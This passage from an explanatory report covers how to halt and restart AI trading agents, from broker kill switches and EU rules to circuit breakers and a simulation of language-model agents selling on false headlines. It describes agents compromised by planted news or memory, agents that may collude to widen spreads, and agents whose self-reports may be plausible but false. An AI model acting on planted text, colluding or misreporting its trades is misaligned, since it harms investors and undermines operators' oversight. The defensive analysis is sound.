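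5. **Check the result.** The operator uses the broker's records, never the agent's own report.

The last step takes care because an order can still trade while the request to cancel it is on its way. The operator should wait until the broker lists no open orders, note the time of the last trade, and compare the positions with those recorded before the halt. To test the block, the operator can use the old key to try to buy one share at a limit far below the market price. The broker should refuse the order, but if it doesn't, the low limit makes a trade unlikely.

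FIA recommends that exchanges provide a way to view and cancel orders that doesn't depend on the trading system. FIA also says that a trader must not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has activated. If the desk's own systems fail completely, the broker can act for it. The exchange is a further backup for its members. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a trading venue to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so.

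### Kill-switch duties under RTS 6

Under Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. A firm whose agents all trade under one identity would not meet these requirements, because it could cancel all its orders but not just those of one agent.

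According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the firm may combine several switches and procedures instead of using one physical button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders, or any subset, at once.

Article 12 covers only orders that haven't traded. It doesn't require a firm to close its positions, and cancelling an order doesn't stop an algorithm from sending another. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring plans for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. The shutdown must not cause disorderly trading, and the firm must test these plans every year. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be in constant contact with someone who does.

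The annual stress test must also show that the kill switch and other controls work at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Heavy traffic can make such systems unreliable, as when Knight's monitoring screen produced inaccurate reports during the surge of trades.

Firms that give clients direct electronic access must be able to stop a client's orders and suspend the service. Such a firm can therefore stop an agent from trading through it even if the agent's owner is asleep or refuses to believe that anything is wrong.

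These duties don't ensure that firms are ready. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the FCA's 2025 review, lists unclear ownership of trade controls and out-of-date documents among the weaknesses. If staff don't know who is responsible for the kill switch, they may spend the first few minutes of an incident finding out.

Surveys give little evidence of how many firms are prepared to halt a trading agent. Wang and Saxena cite one by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits when banks feel unprepared. The figure also combines two controls, and a bank's AI models may assess loans or answer customers rather than trade.

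An older trade-association survey, reported by Markets Media, suggests the opposite. Every futures broker that responded had "some form of a kill switch or other means to stop order submission". That wording could cover almost anything, and the industry had a reason to look well prepared because it was answering a regulator's consultation. Neither figure measures how long a halt takes, so an operator or regulator would learn more from a timed drill.

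### Freezing positions or selling them

A freeze leaves the desk exposed to the market. Suppose a halted agent's $200,000 sub-account is fully invested, and its daily result has a standard deviation of 1%. Over one hour of a 6.5-hour trading day, the standard deviation is about:

*$200,000 × 1% ÷ √6.5 ≈ $800*

For an account without borrowed money, freezing positions is a better default than selling everything at once. Over an hour's freeze, the positions are about as likely to gain value as to lose it, so the risk is modest. Selling everything is sure to cost money, pushes prices down for others, and may be what an attacker wants. It can also set off further sales. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic selling at a 3% loss usually turned a shock into a collapse.

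Freezing the account is riskier if it has borrowed, sold shares short or bought options that are about to expire. Its losses can grow quickly, and the broker may sell the holdings anyway to protect its loan. Knight Capital couldn't simply freeze, because it had billions of dollars of unwanted positions and too little capital to hold them.

A useful compromise, which FIA also describes, is to block orders that add risk but allow those that reduce it. The policy engine must use the broker's record of positions to determine which orders reduce risk. Selling 100 shares reduces risk if the account owns them, but creates a short position if it doesn't. The TradeTrap agent with the false holdings report lost most of its money through such a short position. During a halt, a person should place the risk-reducing orders, because an attacker may still control the agent's choice of what to sell.

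### False halts and late halts

A sensitive trigger stops agents that are working properly on ordinary busy days, as Wang and Saxena's fast path occasionally did in their simulation. A less sensitive one lets losses build up. The desk can halt the agent first and investigate later, or let it keep trading while a person checks the alarm.

The choice between halting an agent first and checking the alarm first can follow the test for isolating a flagged agent, *p > C ÷ (C + L)*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *C* is the cost of a false halt, and *L* is the loss per minute multiplied by the minutes a person needs to check the alarm. If that chance is 9%, the check takes five minutes and a false halt costs $200, halting first is cheaper once the loss exceeds about $400 a minute. If order caps keep a compromised agent's losses to $50 a minute, the operator has time to check first.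 An agent that can lose $1,000 a minute should stop before anyone checks the alarm. For a system like Knight's, which lost $10 million a minute, halting first would be cheaper even if only one alarm in 100,000 were real and a false halt cost $500.

### One person to stop, two to restart

Requiring two people to approve a halt protects against panic and malice, but it also makes the halt slower and less reliable. Suppose the operator and the deputy can each be reached within a minute 90% of the time, independently. If either can approve a halt, at least one is available 99% of the time, but if both must approve, they are both available only 81% of the time.

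Either person alone should therefore be able to stop trading. Restarting is less urgent, and a mistake can repeat the original loss, so it should require two people. A person with the stop key could still misuse it, for example by keeping the desk out of a falling market, but the damage is limited if the key can only block and cancel orders. FIA also wants exchanges to register the staff who may use their kill switches and to warn them of the consequences before they use one. CQG's screen requires confirmation, which takes a few seconds but may help the user catch a wrong account number.

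The hard stop may seem to conflict with a view that has become more common among regulators. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) argued that it probably isn't realistic to have a person, the "human in the loop", approve everything that agents do. A simple calculation supports her argument. If each of 150,000 agent accounts placed one order a day and a person spent one minute reviewing each order, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, the work of more than 300 people.

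A human in the loop approves each action beforehand, while a hard stop requires one decision about whether the agent may trade at all. A firm can give up approving each action and still keep the hard stop, but it then depends more heavily on its monitor to detect trouble, because no person sees every order.

The person also has to be awake, and agents can trade at night and at weekends in some markets. A small desk could have the policy engine freeze its agents whenever nobody has confirmed that they are on duty, but it would miss some good trades. A desk that doesn't want to miss them needs a second person on call, or much lower caps outside working hours.

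FIA argues that a kill switch may become redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate checks on orders. This argument is more convincing for conventional software than for language-model agents. An attacker can keep every order within its cap, for example by building up a position in one stock slowly at first. A person who learns that the agent's news feed has been hacked shouldn't have to wait for a breach of the caps before halting the agent.

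### Trades that nobody can cancel

Halting an agent can't undo its completed trades, even on an ordinary exchange. Venues can cancel trades in limited cases, such as a malfunction of their own systems, but trades that result from a participant's bad decision normally stand.

There is even less time to stop cryptocurrency trades made on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agent's wallet authorises a transfer by signing it with a private key. Wang and Saxena note that these transfers are final and that the network confirms them within seconds. There is no broker who could cancel a signed transfer after it has been sent. Nobody can revoke the private key of an ordinary wallet either, so if a thief has copied it, the owner has to move the remaining money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

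The controls therefore have to apply before a transfer is signed. The agent should propose transfers to a separate signing program, which holds the key and checks the amount and recipient against fixed rules. The hard stop switches off this program. The program can also wait an hour before signing a transfer to an unfamiliar address, which gives the operator time to intervene.

A delay works less well for trades, because the price may move before the program signs. For trades, the best protection is to keep little money in the agent's wallet and the rest under a key that the signing program doesn't have. A thief can then take no more than the balance in the agent's wallet.

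### Finding the cause before restarting

None of the 15 designs Wang and Saxena reviewed has a recovery procedure that starts after a crash. Seven get partial credit because they learn continuously from results, but an agent that learns from a corrupted day may carry the damage forward. Wang and Saxena recommend freezing trading, saving the agent's state, and replaying the day with clean data.

Before changing anything, the desk preserves the evidence by making a read-only copy of the agent's memory, instructions, messages, tool results and orders. It also records the exact model version and settings, since a supplier may update the model. The agent shouldn't write the account of what happened, because it may have read the attacker's text and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any trade.

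The operator traces the first bad order back to the proposal, the reports behind it and their sources, and compares prices and positions with the broker's records at each step. That order may have been placed long before the first loss, and a planted memory may be older still.

To find which input caused a trade, the desk replays the day in a sandbox with no trading key, replacing one suspect input at a time. Language models don't always give the same answer, so each version needs several runs. If the agent sells in ten out of ten runs with a suspect article and in one out of ten without it, the article is the likely cause. If it sells in nine out of ten runs both with and without the article, the operator should look for another cause.

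A replay is less reliable when the agent's orders were large, because the recorded prices still include the effect of those orders after the desk has removed the false article.

A replay also helps distinguish the three kinds of failure. A compromised agent should behave normally once the planted text is removed, while a faulty one will often repeat its mistake on clean data. If many sound agents sold at the same time, each may make the same defensible decision again. In that case no single agent needs repair, and the desk should lower the cap on their combined orders.

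The test system must stay separate from the live one. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data. One of its desks was still using that data to generate prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight mainly fixed that one system and did not examine whether others could send erroneous orders.

The desk quarantines everything the agent saved to memory since the earliest time the compromise could have begun. It rebuilds the record of positions from the broker's data and restores other entries only after checking them. Lessons the agent drew from the event itself need the same treatment because they can be dangerous. For example, the agent might conclude from one hoax that it should ignore all bad news.

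Restoring an old backup is quicker but can bring the problem back. If the attacker planted the false memory a month ago, a backup from last week will contain it too. Knight's engineers made this kind of mistake when they returned seven servers to older software that contained the fault.

### Resuming under lower caps

Before the agent trades again, the desk replaces any key that the attacker could have copied and deletes all orders that were waiting when the halt began. Otherwise the agent's first act might be to send decisions based on yesterday's prices. It then resumes in stages, again with invented settings:

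| Stage | What the agent may do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Propose trades, which a person reviews and nobody executes | 20 proposals |
| Small orders | Trade with all caps at 10% of their usual level | 40 orders |
| Half caps | Trade with all caps at 50% | 40 orders |
| Normal caps | Trade as before, after two people have approved | No limit |

A short run of good decisions is weak evidence that the agent is fixed. If it still makes a bad decision one time in 20, the chance of seeing no bad decisions in 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. After 60 decisions, the chance falls to about 5%, but at four decisions a day, 60 decisions take 15 trading days. The desk can gather evidence faster by replaying older days in the sandbox, though a replay won't reveal a fault in the live connection to the broker.

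Wang and Saxena also suggest borrowing less and confirming news more strictly after an incident. If the repair substantially changed the trading system, RTS 6 requires investment firms to test it again and have a designated person authorise its use. They must also record what changed, when, and who made and approved the change.

A desk that has halted several agents should restart them one at a time. If they all restarted at once after a steep fall, they would read the same low price and could send orders within the same few minutes.

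## Stopping trading across a whole market

When agents at hundreds of firms all sell because of the same headline, no single owner or broker can stop them all, but an exchange can pause trading in the stock. American stock markets adopted circuit breakers, which pause trading for all participants, after the crash of October 1987. Price moves trigger these pauses, so they work the same way whether the sellers are people, conventional programs or trading agents.

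### Limit Up-Limit Down

The American system for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, dates from 2013 and was a response to the flash crash of May 2010. It keeps trades within a price band and pauses the stock if the price gets stuck at the edge. For a large company's stock that has been trading at around $100, it works as follows:

1. **Reference price.** The system averages the prices of trades over the past five minutes, which gives $100. It updates this reference only when the average has changed by at least 1%.
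2. **Band.** The largest companies' stocks may trade up to 5% above or below the reference, here between $95 and $105. Most smaller companies' stocks have a 10% band, and stocks at $3 or less have wider ones.
3. **Limit state.** Nobody can trade below $95. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and buyers don't take all the shares on offer there, a 15-second clock starts.
4. **Pause.** If those offers are still there after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every American trading venue.
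5. **Reopening.** The listing exchange collects bids and asks and restarts trading with an auction at a single price. It can extend the pause if sellers still far outnumber buyers.

The 15 seconds give buyers a chance to respond. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a single sale of 12,500 shares would lower the price to $95, but value traders would immediately start buying about 400 shares a second. The price would soon rise above $95, and trading would continue without a pause.

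A slower fall may not trigger a pause because the band follows the price down. If agents sell 400 shares a second in the simulated market, the price falls by almost 5% in two minutes. After about 90 seconds the five-minute average has dropped by 1%, so the lower limit moves to about $94, and the price never reaches it. Wang and Saxena would count a 5% fall as a flash crash, yet Limit Up-Limit Down would not pause the stock. A stock that fell steadily by 1% a minute could lose nearly 10% in ten minutes without leaving its band.

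### Market-wide circuit breakers

A separate rule stops all American stock trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

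The first two levels can each halt the market only once a day.

Today's retail trading agents could not by themselves cause a fall anywhere near these thresholds. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $100 million in mid-2026, while the companies in the index are worth tens of trillions. Even the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 lowered the index by only about 1%. A hoax about one company could ruin the people who sold its shares and barely move the index.

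### Cutting off a member

An exchange can also disconnect a member, a firm with the right to send it orders. European Union rules require trading venues to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders after the venue or a regulator suspends that member. Disconnection is a good remedy when one firm is the source of the problem, as Knight Capital was in 2012.

Cutting off a member at the exchange works less well for trading agents, because the exchange usually knows which member sent an order but not whether a customer's agent decided to place it. Cutting off a broker stops all its customers. At Robinhood in September 2026, that would have meant blocking about 190 other customers for every one with an agent account. If the broker passes its orders to a trading firm that fills them itself, the exchange may never see them.

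### Do pauses calm markets?

The flash crash of 2010 provides some of the best evidence for pausing trading. According to the American regulators' joint report, a pause of only five seconds in the main stock-index futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards. But many individual stocks kept falling, and some traded for a cent, because the pause covered only the futures exchange and left sellers free to trade elsewhere.

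The 7% circuit breaker halted the American market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. Its members run and use the system, so they are not neutral judges, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. The halts may have made trading more orderly, but the S&P 500 still closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, ending three of the four days below the level that had triggered the halt.

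The main argument against circuit breakers is that they can make investors sell sooner. An investor who needs to sell today may hurry when a halt looks likely, for fear of being unable to sell later. Those sales push the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt and encourage others to sell, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect in a mathematical model, where a circuit breaker makes the price more volatile as it nears the threshold and more likely to reach it.

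China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the circuit breaker's first day, the index fell by 5%, then reached 7% less than ten minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January, it reached 7% within a few minutes of reopening, and the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

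The design made a rush likely, because only two percentage points separated the pause from closure, compared with six between the first two American levels. The case is weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general, because prices might have fallen steeply anyway. Investors were also worried about the economy, the currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

Pausing many stocks separately can also distort the prices of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 American stocks and exchange-traded funds, which are funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they couldn't work out that value while many of the shares were paused, and some funds' prices fell far below it. The exchanges and the SEC later changed the procedures for reopening trading.

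Language-model agents may also be too slow to use a short pause. If each decision takes about four minutes, as in TradingAgents, an agent needs four to eight minutes to complete a decision that takes the pause into account, so only about a quarter of agents would finish within the five minutes. Those that do may read the same false headline and decide to sell again. The pause helps most if somebody uses it to publish a correction.

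### From the Sintra speech to the November record

Several authorities considered trading agents in 2026, and the Bank of England has discussed a market-wide stop most directly. In April it told members of Parliament that it was testing how AI might affect the financial system, including through herding. It rejected their description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

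On 30 June, at a central-bankers' conference in Sintra, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails in case defective AI models set off a crash. Like a circuit breaker or a kill switch, these would restrict or halt trading across the whole market. She posed this as a research question and didn't propose a design or say who would operate the guardrails. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether rules that treat all technologies alike are still enough. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

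The research Breeden referred to includes a simulated market that the Bank is building with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that the project will compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. An outline of the planned report, under the same title, adds that it will cover the effects of market stress and possible interventions. The project may reveal which designs lead agents to herd. It may reveal less about how fast a stop would have to work, because choosing a portfolio is slower than reacting to a crash.

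Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) whether trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to the law firm Ashurst, he concluded that trading algorithms need built-in stop limits and external human oversight, including kill switches. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

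Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in his speech "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Circuit breakers offer little protection against collusion, because agents can collude without making the price fall. For example, agents that all kept a wide gap between their bids and asks would overcharge everyone who traded with them.

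The full Committee met eight days later and judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It also noted that agents can together destabilise a market even when each acts as intended, and concluded that the adequacy of system-level safeguards would need to be assessed. None of the outstanding formal recommendations in the record's annex concerns AI agents.

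The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on 10 June about sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes 12 practices on matters such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents. These are mostly tasks for individual firms. AI is also among the FSB's priorities for 2027, and the final work programme should follow early that year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

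In the United States, House Democrats have asked the SEC about trading agents. Bank regulators' guidance on model risk reportedly leaves out agentic AI. That guidance is for banks, so even if it covered agentic AI, it would not give anyone the power to stop agents across a market.

| Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down and the market-wide circuit breakers | Yes, on American stock markets |
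| Duty to cancel a suspended member's orders | Yes, on trading venues in the European Union |
| Speeches by Breeden and Hall | No |
| Financial Policy Committee's November judgements on agents | No, since they include no formal recommendation |
| Project Logos | No, it is research |
| FSB's practices | No, the FSB can't make law |
| House Democrats' questions | No, they create no duties for trading firms |
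| American guidance on model risk | No, and it reportedly excludes agentic AI |

### The case for relying on existing rules

Britain's FCA is not asking for new powers over AI for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told members of Parliament on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Rules that apply whether or not AI is involved are easier to use in a crisis, because nobody has to work out whether an AI system is responsible before pausing a stock. They also give firms no reason to disguise an agent as a conventional program.

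A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October gives some support to waiting. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2%, or about two firms, had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500 notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 responses and don't describe the whole sector. The survey also covers only financial firms' own systems, not the agents that private investors connect to their brokers.

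The weakness of this position is that the existing pauses start only after the price has moved. In the 2013 hoax, people had sold at bad prices before anyone could have declared a pause. The FCA plans to work with industry on agents' identity and delegated authority, and to extend its incident reporting to near misses involving AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's published examples of good practice are useful to firms but only illustrative.

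### When stopping agents makes a fall worse

A market-wide stop that applied only to agents would let people keep trading, and it could begin before losses reached the 5% or 7% that existing rules require. It would be most useful when a false report misleads agents but not people.

The danger is that some of the agents may be buying. Take the 5% fall in the simulated market, at which value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them. Suppose that trading agents account for a share *a* of the selling and a share *b* of the value traders' demand. If somebody stops them all, the price settles at:

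*fall = 5% × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)*

| Agents' share of selling | Agents' share of buying | Fall with no stop | Fall after stopping all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 8% |

The stop helps only if agents make up a larger share of the sellers than of the buyers. This is likely in a panic over a headline that most agents believe. But if a large human or institutional seller started the fall, agents might be among the few buyers left, and stopping them would turn a 5% fall into an 8% fall.

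Blocking only the agents' sales would in theory avoid this problem, reducing the fall to 2.5% in the first row and 4% in the last. But a market maker that can't sell will probably stop buying as well. Owners of ordinary agents would also be unable to sell while other investors sold and prices fell, unless they could log in and place orders themselves.

Existing circuit breakers halt trading for everyone, so nobody has to make these choices. This is fairer between agents and people, but it prevents willing buyers from ending the fall in prices.

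### What an earlier stop would need

To stop agents before prices move, somebody has to recognise their orders. In the Bank of England record, the Committee calls for traceability: knowing which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. European transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind an investment firm's trade, but that algorithm can be anything from a simple timer to a language-model agent. An order from a private investor's agent can look like any other customer order.

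A broker could label the key an agent uses, so that every order sent with that key carries the label. This is more reliable than asking the agent to label its own orders, because a compromised agent could leave the label off. But this method would miss an agent that logs in with its owner's ordinary password. A stop that covers only honestly labelled agents would also leave some of the most dangerous ones trading.

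The orders then have to be visible in one place while there is still time to act. Each broker sees only its own customers' orders, and each exchange sees only its own order book. America's Consolidated Audit Trail combines records from brokers and exchanges, but firms may report as late as the next morning, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late for a halt. In Britain, the FCA receives about a billion rows of market data a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), and is building an AI agent to speed up its monitoring so that it can tackle market abuse sooner, not to stop trades as they arrive.

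A market order trades as soon as it reaches the exchange, so even perfect data would come too late without a short delay. Exchanges could hold labelled orders for five seconds and count them before releasing them. For an agent that takes four minutes to decide, this would add only about 2% to the total time. A market-making agent couldn't accept the delay, because other traders would take its bids and asks before it could update them.

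A possible trigger is the number of shares agents are waiting to sell, compared with the number bid for near the current price. If 500 agents each try to sell 300 shares and the bids within 5% of the price total 50,000 shares, the agents are trying to sell three times as many shares as those bids would buy. The exchange could then release the orders gradually or hold them until a person has checked the news.

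The trigger would have to be extremely accurate. American stock markets are open for 390 minutes a day on about 252 days a year. Checking once a minute would mean about 98,000 checks a year, so even if only one in 10,000 were wrong, agents would face about ten false stops a year. A published trigger could also be abused. An attacker could spread a rumour to make agents queue up to sell, wait for the stop to remove them, and trade against whoever was left. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but then honest firms couldn't plan for a stop or check that it was justified.

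Someone also needs the authority to stop trading on every venue. American law allows the SEC to suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, and in all stocks for up to 90 days unless the President objects. These powers are too drastic for a false headline that a company can correct in ten minutes. A different regulator oversees most futures, and neither can give orders to an exchange in London or Tokyo. An effective plan would name the person who decides in each country, the people they must call, and the conditions for restarting trading.

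Companies that supply language models could stop many agents without involving any exchange, by refusing their requests. This would reach agents at different brokers and in other countries, but it would leave their existing orders in the book. It would also disable agents that were buying or trying to reduce their risk. An accidental outage at a large supplier would have the same effect. The Bank of England record notes that Britain's special regime for critical suppliers would only partly address such risks from AI.

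Crypto markets are the hardest to include in a market-wide halt. They never close, so there is no agreed closing price from the previous day and no quiet period in which to investigate. The same token trades on many platforms around the world, and no listing exchange can pause it on all of them. A company that runs a platform can freeze its customers' accounts, and issuers of some stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar) can freeze coins at particular addresses. On a decentralised exchange, a program on a blockchain carries out the trades, and there may be no operator who can stop it.

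A stop that covered only stocks could push selling into other markets, such as cryptocurrency. An agent that needs cash but can't sell its shares might sell its cryptocurrency instead, at night or on a weekend, when few people are watching. An owner whose agent trades in both markets can limit this by giving the agent a separate key and cap for each.

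## Testing the controls together in a simulated market

A cap, a source check and a halt can each work when tested alone and still fail when several hundred agents sell the same stock within a few minutes. To test several such controls together, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then let up to 800 agents trade the same way in a simulated market, with and without controls.

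### How the three models traded

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each of Wang and Saxena's 108 market descriptions combined one of nine recent price changes (from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), one of three large American stocks, and one of two kinds of position (just bought, or already down 3%). Half of the descriptions also included a headline about a regulator's investigation. Only DeepSeek and, less often, Gemini sold because the price had fallen, but all three models usually sold after the headline.

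Other bad news had much the same effect. When the headline reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. The effect persisted when the prompt imitated a trading firm, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged caution. Wang and Saxena conclude that a multi-agent trading system which ends in a single trader agent has the same weakness.

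The imitation prompt may overstate how often some real systems would sell. In their follow-up, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) ran complete pipelines and found that planted information changed 74% of decisions when agents debated as equals, but only 9% when they were organized in a hierarchy.

The models also traded on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest is a fake press release from 2000, which said that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. The table shows the share of decisions in which each model sold.

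| Hoax | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 (without Obama's name) | 99% | 96% | Almost never |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 99% | 90% | Almost never |

Checking the source label probably wouldn't have stopped any of these hoaxes, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a commercial news wire.

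### One simulated hour and three shocks

In the simulated market, agents trade one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. The market uses the price rule in which each sale lowers the price and value traders gradually push it back up. Every agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs for a decision, with staggered starting times. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probability that Wang and Saxena measured for its model in a similar situation.

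Each setting ran 50 times with the same set of random price movements as the others, so any difference between settings comes from the agents or the controls. A flash crash here means a price fall of at least 5%. One of three shocks begins after ten minutes.

| Shock | Fall without agents | Result with DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | Flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs from 300 |
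| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | Flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300 |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes ("outside crash") | 9.2% | Average fall of 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800 |

Luna and Gemini agents caused crashes after the headline about as often as DeepSeek agents. When only the price fell, Luna agents had no effect on the two sell programs, but 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller program into a flash crash in 92% of runs. After the Emulex release, 200 agents of any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs.

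The price rule helps explain why so few agents are enough. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents, so 400 DeepSeek agents sell about 112,000 shares within 240 seconds, or 467 a second. Steady selling at that rate would hold the price about 5.8% (467 ÷ 80) below its true value. With 200 agents, the same calculation gives 2.9%, which is too small a drop to count as a flash crash.

With 200 agents, the market still crashed in 92% of runs because the sales arrived in blocks of 300 shares while liquidity was shrinking, so each block moved the price further. When Wang and Saxena kept liquidity constant, 200 agents never caused a crash.

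The agents' owners paid for much of this. With 400 agents, the owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings after the false headline, although the share was still worth $100.

### What each control changed

Wang and Saxena tested three controls, which applied to every agent in the market:

- **Automatic halt.** When the price falls within a minute by more than three times its normal variation, ordinary software freezes new orders for ten minutes.
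- **Hard limits.** An agent can't hold more than 300 shares, and it stops trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
- **Corroboration.** An agent ignores a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Smaller sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
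| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration appears to work perfectly against the headline because the simulation assumes that no second source confirms it. In practice, another website may copy the story. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Corroboration also doesn't protect against the sell programs, because agents react to the price changes those programs cause.

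The hard limits prevented the agents from deepening the outside crash, but 6% of headline runs still ended in a flash crash. In those runs, many agents had sold before any of them had lost 3%.

Adding hard limits to the automatic halt makes no difference in this table. This is weak evidence against hard limits, because the experiment includes only sudden shocks to the whole market. An agent that slowly loses money while the price stays stable would never trigger the halt, so its loss limit would have to stop it.

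The sell programs also last no longer than the freeze. An hour-long decline would be a harder test, because agents could start selling again each time a freeze ended.

### A loss limit that sells

A stop-loss order is a common alternative to halting an agent. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt at a 3% loss with a sale at the same level, the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

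Suppose 400 agents all bought at about $100. When the price falls to $97, the first stop-loss orders trigger, and their sales lower the price enough to trigger more. Together, the 400 agents have 120,000 shares to sell. If they sell them all before the value traders can respond, the price falls by 120,000 × $0.0004, or $48, even without a loss of liquidity. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models a related problem by linking a fund's forced sales to a distressed seller in a simulated order book.

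A limit that only halts the agent has the opposite effect. As the price falls, more agents stop trading, so fewer shares are for sale. In the stop-loss version, all 150 outside crashes became collapses even with the automatic halt switched on, because the stop-loss orders used the broker's prices and bypassed the freeze.

An owner may still want a stop-loss for a small holding in a heavily traded stock, where the sale would barely move the price. The danger comes when many owners set stop-losses at similar prices, and an owner usually can't see how many others have done so.

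### Why the exchange pause never started

Wang and Saxena also added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down with a 5% band. It didn't trigger a pause in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the band moved down as they sold. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

In the outside crash, the exchange paused trading about twice per run. The 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. This was smaller than the 17.3% fall without pauses but larger than the fall with the automatic halt.

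The exchange pause might perform even worse in a real market of this size. The simulated share is about as thinly traded as a smaller company's. Most such stocks have a 10% band, and a 9.6% fall wouldn't reach its edge even if the band stayed still.

### The cost of false halts

The automatic halt also froze trading when nothing was wrong. Under the price rule, one-minute price changes in a calm market have a standard deviation of about 5 cents, so a fall of about 16 cents triggers the halt. A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so two agents that happen to sell that many within a few seconds of each other can halt trading for everyone.

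| 400 agents in a calm hour | False halts at three standard deviations | False halts at five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Luna | 0 (the agents don't trade) | 0 (the agents don't trade) |

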